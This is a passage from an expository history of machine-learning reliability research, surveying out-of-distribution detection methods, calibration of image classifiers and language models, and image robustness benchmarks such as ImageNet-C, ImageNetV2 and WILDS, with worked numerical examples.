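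**Energy scores** keep information that softmax discards. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of 14, 11 and 10 both give a top probability of 0.94. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) instead used the energy, −log(Σ eᶠ), where f runs over the logits. The energy is −4.07 in the first case and −14.07 in the second. Lower energy counts as more familiar, on the idea that training tends to lower the energy of the images a network learns from. With a CIFAR-10 network, replacing the softmax score with energy cut the average miss rate over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on outliers to directly widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

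### Rankings that change with the test

Liu and colleagues compared all these methods on the same kind of network. The table gives each method's average miss rate over the six OOD datasets.

| Method | Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Network trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 73.6% |
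| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy with outlier training | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Energy has a lower miss rate than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, but its miss rate is almost 20 percentage points higher on CIFAR-100. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Mahalanobis distance has the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.933 against 0.919).

OpenOOD, a benchmark published in 2022, gave researchers a common set of datasets and rules, which makes comparisons between detection methods fairer. It separates *near-OOD* images, which show new kinds of object but look similar to the training images, from *far-OOD* images, which also differ in appearance. The method that works best on one kind of unfamiliar input may not work best on another.

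*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) recomputes an existing familiarity score on several noisy copies of each image and compares two ways of summarizing the results, the median score and how much the scores vary. In tests on OpenOOD's datasets with a CIFAR-10 network, the variation missed 47.7% of house numbers, against 59.8% for the median, but it missed 84.2% of texture pictures, against 53.8%. A developer therefore needs some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be before choosing a detector by its average rank, but a detector is most needed when nobody has that idea.

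### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Some researchers expected generative models to avoid these difficulties. Such a model learns the distribution of the training images themselves, p(x), so an image with a low p(x) should be unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that the models could assign a higher p(x) to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

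Researchers trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of a pixel if the model were used for compression. Lower numbers mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average house number was more likely under the model by about 3,300 bits. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

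Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the shape of the learned distribution. A simpler model shows how an unusual image can have a high likelihood. Suppose a model treats all 3,072 values in an image as independent draws from a normal distribution. It gives its highest density to the image in which every value is average, which is a plain grey square. Yet a random draw looks like static and practically never like a grey square.

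Hendrycks and colleagues encountered the same problem with another generative model, whose AUROC against house numbers was 0.158, far worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised it to 0.758, but this method requires training the model on other images, a step the density approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures share a cause that better scoring formulas can't remove. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the image's features are far from those of the training images.

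Their simplest demonstration is a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It learned no features for telling cats from dogs, because its task did not require any. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection, contain several objects, so high uncertainty about them is reasonable even though they are familiar. The uncertainty scores separated these photographs from a set of OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

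Generative models also don't directly estimate whether an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD depend on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a model of the training data estimates only p(x). In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, has a higher AUROC of about 0.92 because it assigns lower density to larger values.

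They also examined the usual remedies:

- Measuring the disagreement among many plausible versions of a model became less useful as training data increased, because the versions converged.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only for objects resembling the examples used to train it. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
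- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new kinds of object, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percent on familiar objects in changed conditions.

The last of these results suggests that two goals of the 2016 agenda, good performance under shift and warnings of failure, can conflict. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of images can reduce its ability to handle them. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide which they want. A model should usually try to read X-rays from a new hospital, but it has no correct answer to give when shown an entirely new kind of object.

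Their argument is strongest for new classes, since ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to represent distinctions it has never had to make. Existing detectors can still be useful, because even an imperfect one can prevent accidents if it catches some failures and people can tolerate its false alarms. When an input still has a right answer, a measure of uncertainty about that answer may even be more useful to the user than a judgment about where the input came from, as the 2016 speech experiment suggests.

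### Better detection from larger models

Better underlying models also raised detection scores, largely independently of the detectors. Li and colleagues cite *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), by Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, among work finding that larger models pretrained on large datasets reliably do better on detection benchmarks. These models learn richer features. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats during pretraining can detect that a dog doesn't belong, even if its current task covers only cats and trucks.

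This weakens one argument for treating detection as a separate safety field. If a company trains a larger model to recognise images better, and its detection score rises as a by-product, the higher score isn't evidence that anyone did safety research. Users still benefit from the better warnings, but ordinary AI development would have given them some of that benefit regardless of what detection researchers did.

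Detection methods still matter at scale, however. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD images, to see how well a detector could do if it knew the OOD images in advance. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on a difficult near-OOD test. The best detector without that advance knowledge did worse, and the gap between the two stayed large as models grew. Li and colleagues call the classifier's shortfall irreducible, which is too strong a claim about all detectors, because they tested only a linear boundary on features from one late layer. Lee and colleagues had found that features from earlier layers often worked better for detecting OOD images.

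Tests that keep the network fixed also provide evidence that methods matter. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compared detectors on one standard ImageNet network. The softmax baseline missed 64.8% of OOD images, the energy score missed 57.5%, and their best combination missed 17.0%. But on the near-OOD task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, their gains over the best earlier method were marginal. Specialised methods have made clear progress on images that look different, but much less on unfamiliar things that look ordinary.

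### The field in 2026 and its safety motive

Newer detectors still build on the old ones. Most classifiers average each feature over the whole image before making a decision. *Catalyst* takes the values from before this averaging, summarises them by their mean, spread or maximum, and multiplies the energy score by the result. Stoica and colleagues add noise to an image and raise scores that are both high and stable. This works with softmax or energy scores and doesn't require retraining the network. Both teams still test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

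Researchers still emphasize safety when they present this work. Hassan and colleagues open by calling OOD detection "critical for the safe deployment of deep neural networks", and Stoica and colleagues begin in almost the same terms. They mostly mean the safety of particular applications, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Neither group argues in its opening that the method would help control a system much more capable than a person.

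The earlier papers were already only weakly connected to the 2016 agenda. Liang and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the point that classifiers should be aware of uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues cited it in passing when discussing the use of networks in real-world systems. The papers on outlier exposure and energy scores did not cite it. Citations are an imperfect guide to motive, though. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, helped fund the research on outlier exposure. Liu and colleagues, in their statement on broader impact, named "consumer and business applications" first, followed by transport and health care.

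The methods do not depend on a safety motive. The papers' formulas, datasets and results would be the same without any reference to safety, and a company sorting customers' photographs could use the methods as readily as a hospital. Companies took part from early on. One of ODIN's three inventors worked at Facebook, and the bank Capital One helped to fund the 2025 critique and employed one of its authors. Much of the work would probably have happened without the safety framing, but it might have come later, since Hendrycks and Gimpel published so soon after the 2016 agenda and named it as a reason for caring about the problem.

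A safety motive could make more difference to what researchers test. Someone worried about accidents would want to know how well a detector handles very rare OOD inputs, new objects that look ordinary, and deliberate attempts to fool it. Stoica and colleagues test the last case by altering OOD images to pass as familiar and familiar images to trigger alarms. They report AUROC gains of up to 0.40 over earlier methods under these attacks. But the standard tests still don't cover what happens after an alarm.

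## Matching confidence to accuracy, from 2017

An OOD detector only has to rank inputs, but acting on a model's confidence also requires calibration. If a hospital has a doctor review only the diagnoses made with less than 90% confidence, it is relying on the rest to be right at least 90% of the time.

### How researchers measure calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. For example, if it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, 80 should be right.

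A finite test has too few answers at any exact confidence p to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error* is the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the ECE is 10 points and the RMS error is √(0.5 × 20²), or about 14 points.

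Both measures depend on where researchers set the bin boundaries, and a useless model can get a perfect score on either. If 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the calculation needs no bins. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

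The Brier score splits into two parts. If a model assigns confidence p to a group of answers and a fraction a of them are right, their average score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term measures calibration. The second, called *refinement*, is small when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong. For a model that uses several levels of confidence, each term is averaged over the levels.

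Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3, so its Brier score is 0.21. Model B is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence. Its calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so its Brier score is 0.0575. Model A has the better ECE (0 against 10 points), but model B has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. A better Brier score can therefore come from general capabilities alone, which complicates its use as a safety measure.

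### Overconfident networks and a simple repair

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues tested newer networks on six image datasets and several text datasets, and found that they were typically not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

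The paper's explanation starts with the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. In one training run, test errors fell from 29% to 27% during this stage, but the loss on test images rose as the network got worse at estimating its chance of being right.

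The most effective fix was *temperature scaling*. Like ODIN, it divides every logit by a constant T, but developers choose T to make the probabilities fit a held-out set of labelled examples. For example, dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by 2 reduces the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding T took a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

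This success depended on the held-out and test examples coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues stated explicitly.

### Confidence under distributional shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when that assumption fails. The team, most of whom worked at Google, trained classifiers and chose the temperature using ordinary photographs, then tested on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The distortions didn't change what the photographs showed, so every image still had a right answer.

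They compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including *deep ensembles*. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten networks that started training from different random values. When the networks disagree, averaging lowers the ensemble's confidence. For example, if one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each.

The team also trained a model on 37 million examples to predict clicks on online ads, and created a shift by randomly replacing some of the input categories. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the level that the worst quarter exceeded.

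| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% / 28.8% | 10.2% / 16.4% | 9.7% / 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% / 18.0% | 7.2% / 12.9% | 11.3% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% / 11.0% | 3.2% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 14.1% |

On photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but much less under severe distortion, where ensembles did better. On ad clicks, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Ensembles did not improve the ECE either, but their median Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385 with no correction, summed over both outcomes).

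A single temperature can correct only the overconfidence present in the held-out data. If blur reduces accuracy much more than it reduces confidence, the old temperature is too low, and a developer without labels for the blurred images has no direct way to choose a new one. Ensembles respond to the new input because their networks can disagree about it, but they take more computation to run. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network gave no benefit under medium or severe distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from size.

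Ensembles also became less reliable as the shift grew. In a test on bacterial DNA that included species absent from the training data, predictions that the best method made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. A system that used those confidence scores to decide when to request help would often fail to request it when needed.

Ovadia and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a reason to care about distributional shift, and they included ad-click data in their benchmark. Reliable probabilities help advertising companies price clicks and doctors decide which scans to check, so the paper could be useful for both safety and commerce.

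### Calibration in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can give it a multiple-choice question and use the probability of each answer's letter as its confidence in that answer. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, were calibrated on familiar kinds of text. On unfamiliar kinds, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older baselines.

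Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied much larger models at Anthropic, an AI company. Their co-authors included Amodei and Olah, who had also co-written the 2016 agenda. The models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and larger models were generally better calibrated. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

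They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly on other tasks. On arithmetic, a predictor trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Also training it on arithmetic and other tasks improved the Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion task, the trivia-only predictor scored 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Like its answers, a model's estimate of its own ability can fail under distributional shift.

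### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text (*pretraining*) and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (*post-training*). OpenAI compared GPT-4 after each stage in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but OpenAI reported that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

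*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next text. If a continuation occurs 70% of the time, a model that gives it 90% has an average loss of about 0.76, and one that gives it 70% has a loss of 0.61. A model can still improve as long as rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss.

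The overconfident image classifiers of 2017 were trained on the same kind of loss as language models, and the difference in calibration probably comes from repetition. The classifiers trained on the same images hundreds of times, until they got nearly all of them right. Language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so they cannot lower the loss as far by memorising it.

Rewarding a model for right answers instead pushes it towards overconfidence. Suppose option A has a 30% chance of being right and option B has a 70% chance. A model that picks each option in those proportions is right 58% of the time, but one that always picks B is right 70% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability the model gives B towards 100%, even though B is right only 70% of the time.

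Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a later method that uses a small pretrained model instead of labelled answers. The method cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

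Post-training can harm calibration, but whether it does depends on the training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. But in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than their pretrained versions at every size tested.

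### Tests that reward guessing

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model must make some errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" in such cases, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

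Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.5 points on average, so the model should answer. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because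 a separate test of false statements would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

Kalai and colleagues make a strong case that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but they did not retrain a model under the new rule to see how much its behaviour would change. Developers can also train for goals that no leaderboard measures. Still, Scale Labs, a site that compares AI models, illustrates the problem. Its leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, reports each model's calibration error but ranks models by accuracy.

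### Measurements from 2026

Recent tests mostly ask a model to write down its confidence as a percentage, since companies often don't give outsiders access to the underlying probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one version of a task, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within one year of the truth. They stated 34.2% on average, but the true chance, based on official life tables, was 9.6%.

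The gap between confidence and accuracy is larger on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported high calibration error in every model tested. Scale AI figures dated 1 May 2026, listed in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, put the error at 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, 47% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from faults in the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting faulty questions lowered the error of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, from 56% to 49%.

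ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Choosing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy, so part of the larger models' advantage may simply be that they got more answers right.

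The most demanding test used problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. They kept 87 problems after removing unsuitable ones. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine of the problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while an estimate of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

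The estimates were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. Selecting problems with high estimates probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence, because many such estimates will be too high. Nine successes are too few to measure precisely how well the estimates ranked the problems.

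A model's stated confidence doesn't always help even to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90% and 100%, so a user has little basis for deciding which to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of judging authors' ages, the stated confidence of five of six models either didn't predict whether they were right or tended to be higher on wrong answers.

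### Why customer demand was not enough

Customers have good reason to want models whose confidence matches their accuracy. A law firm that knew which 5% of a model's answers were doubtful could check those and use the rest. But this demand was not enough to make companies protect calibration as they improved their models. Image networks became more accurate while their probabilities became less reliable, OpenAI released GPT-4 after training that had damaged its calibration, and the most popular tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

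One likely reason is that calibration is harder for customers to judge than accuracy. They can easily compare two accuracy scores, but to check a claim of 90% confidence they need to collect many answers given at that level and find out which were right. Post-training also made GPT-4 better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, which customers care about too, so a company could reasonably accept some loss of calibration in return.

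This history only partly supports Amodei's expectation that companies would underinvest in such work. Researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did much of the work described here, and some of the improvement came with larger models. The work also did not need to be labelled as safety research. Guo and colleagues did not cite the 2016 agenda, though they gave self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as reasons for their work. However, the history is evidence against assuming that ordinary competition will supply enough of a safety property because it is worth money.

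Competition can make the problem harder to fix. If a company trains its model to admit ignorance, the model will score lower on right-or-wrong tests than a rival's model that guesses, even if customers would be better off with the cautious one. Kalai and colleagues therefore direct their proposal at the people who run the main benchmarks, who can change the scoring for every company at once.

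## Robustness benchmarks and the role of general accuracy, 2018 to 2022

Calibration helps users decide when to doubt a model, but they would rather have a model that stays accurate on data unlike its training data. This ability is called out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, and from 2018 researchers built public benchmarks to measure it and rank models. They then found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data were usually more accurate on changed data too, and that the relationship was close, so the most reliable way to rank higher was to build a better model overall.

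### Damaged photographs

Most of the tests build on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes of photographs were the standard test of image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) and expanded the work in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train on these, because a model trained on simulated fog may learn to handle only fog.

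Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared every model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. The *corruption error* for one kind of damage is the model's total error over the five strengths divided by AlexNet's total. The *relative corruption error* first subtracts the errors each network makes on clean images, so it measures how much harm the damage adds:

Relative error = Σ(model's error − its clean error) / Σ(AlexNet's error − its clean error)

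Suppose AlexNet is wrong on 44% of clean images and 84% of foggy ones, while a newer network is wrong on 24% and 65%. The newer network's corruption error is 65/84, or 77%, because it makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does. Its relative corruption error is 41/40, or 103%, because fog raises its error rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 40 for AlexNet.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an average corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that improvements in corruption robustness were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". One early exception was DenseNet-121, which made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a relative corruption error of only 92.8%.

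### New photographs, hard photographs and drawings

ImageNetV2 came from a different worry, that years of choosing network designs by their scores on the same test images might have inflated those scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models. They then did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original dataset, and gave paid online workers nearly the same selection instructions.

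Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the old scores had reflected years of tuning to particular images, the latest models should have gained least on new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.11 points on the new one:

New accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues therefore thought the new images were slightly harder. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they kept the photographs that the most workers had matched to the class, but 11.8 points lower when they reproduced the original test's selection rates as closely as they could. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, which used labels that allow for several objects in a picture, every model lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, while two of the human labellers lost less than one.

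Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, from photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. For example, they downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies and removed those the network classified correctly, which left 8,925. Further filtering and inspection by hand left 80. The full set has 7,500 images from 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Many of the network's mistakes came from relying on backgrounds, such as associating snow with shovels.

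ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) that ResNet-50's error rose from 7.9% on photographs to 63.9% on renditions.

### Tests closer to practical use

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. In one, a model trains on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then classifies images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. In another, it has to recognise animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places. In a third, it has to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the new data than on the old, and existing methods for handling shift did not close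 the gap.

DomainBed tests methods for *domain generalization*, which means training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a new one. Specialised methods use the differences between the sources to look for patterns that hold in all of them, whereas ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), from Facebook's AI laboratory, compared nine algorithms on seven collections of datasets. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched or beat the best of the other eight.

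Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed earlier claims of progress partly to inconsistent experiments, which had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. A developer who picks settings by checking accuracy on the new source relies on advance knowledge of the test, as with the tuning of OOD detectors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, and they tested three such rules.

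### Accuracy on the line

Later studies checked whether the straight line in the ImageNetV2 results also appears on tests that don't closely copy an older one. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found similar lines on other collections of photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at more than 3,000 models and included other kinds of task. The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

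| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs (pretrained networks) | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |

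Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, fell on the same lines as modern networks. A larger network, longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along its line but not off it. For animal photographs, networks without pretraining followed a separate line, and followed it much less closely, with an R² of 0.536.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such lines could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the images gives

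Accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides shows that transformed accuracy is a linear function of skill. The same is true for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so a classifier's transformed accuracy on one test set is a linear function of its transformed accuracy on the other.

The model also explains why better classifiers lose less accuracy. Suppose the new images are harder by half a unit on the transformed scale and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones. A classifier with 84% accuracy drops from 1.0 to 0.5 on that scale, which is 69% accuracy. One with 98% accuracy drops from 2.0 to 1.5, which is 93%.

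Recht and colleagues did not offer this as the true explanation, but it reveals the important assumption that the same images are hard for every classifier, so that a single number describes a classifier's ability on both tests. A special method can beat the line only if it helps more with whatever makes the new images hard than with recognition in general.

### Effective robustness

Papers on new training methods had usually cited higher accuracy on a shifted test as evidence of robustness. But if accuracy on ordinary data also rises, that rise may fully explain the gain. Taori and colleagues therefore defined *effective robustness* as a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary data. They made this prediction using a trend fitted to models trained without any special robustness method.

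By the ImageNetV2 formula, a model with 79.5% ordinary accuracy should score about 68% under shift. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is the 4-point difference. A second model could also reach 72% by raising its ordinary accuracy to 83.1%, but its effective robustness would be zero. Both models make the same number of mistakes on the new images, so a user who only has images like these has no reason to prefer the first. Effective robustness helps identify why a model improved.

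A method can raise a model's effective robustness, meaning its shifted accuracy relative to the trend, while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

Few models in the collection had effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than their standard accuracy predicted. The special robustness methods used in 86 of the models gave little or no consistent benefit across the natural shifts. Performance on artificially damaged images was a poor guide to performance on new photographs. Among models that used special methods or extra data, effective robustness to damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on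 larger and more varied datasets helped most, but only slightly. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 times as much data as standard ImageNet models was 0.23 points below the trend.

Hendrycks and colleagues used tests on ImageNet-R to dispute an early version of this result. They trained networks on distorted copies of photographs, a practice called *data augmentation*. One of their methods, DeepAugment, passes each photograph through a second network whose internal calculations they randomly disrupted. They combined it with AugMix, which blends simpler distortions.

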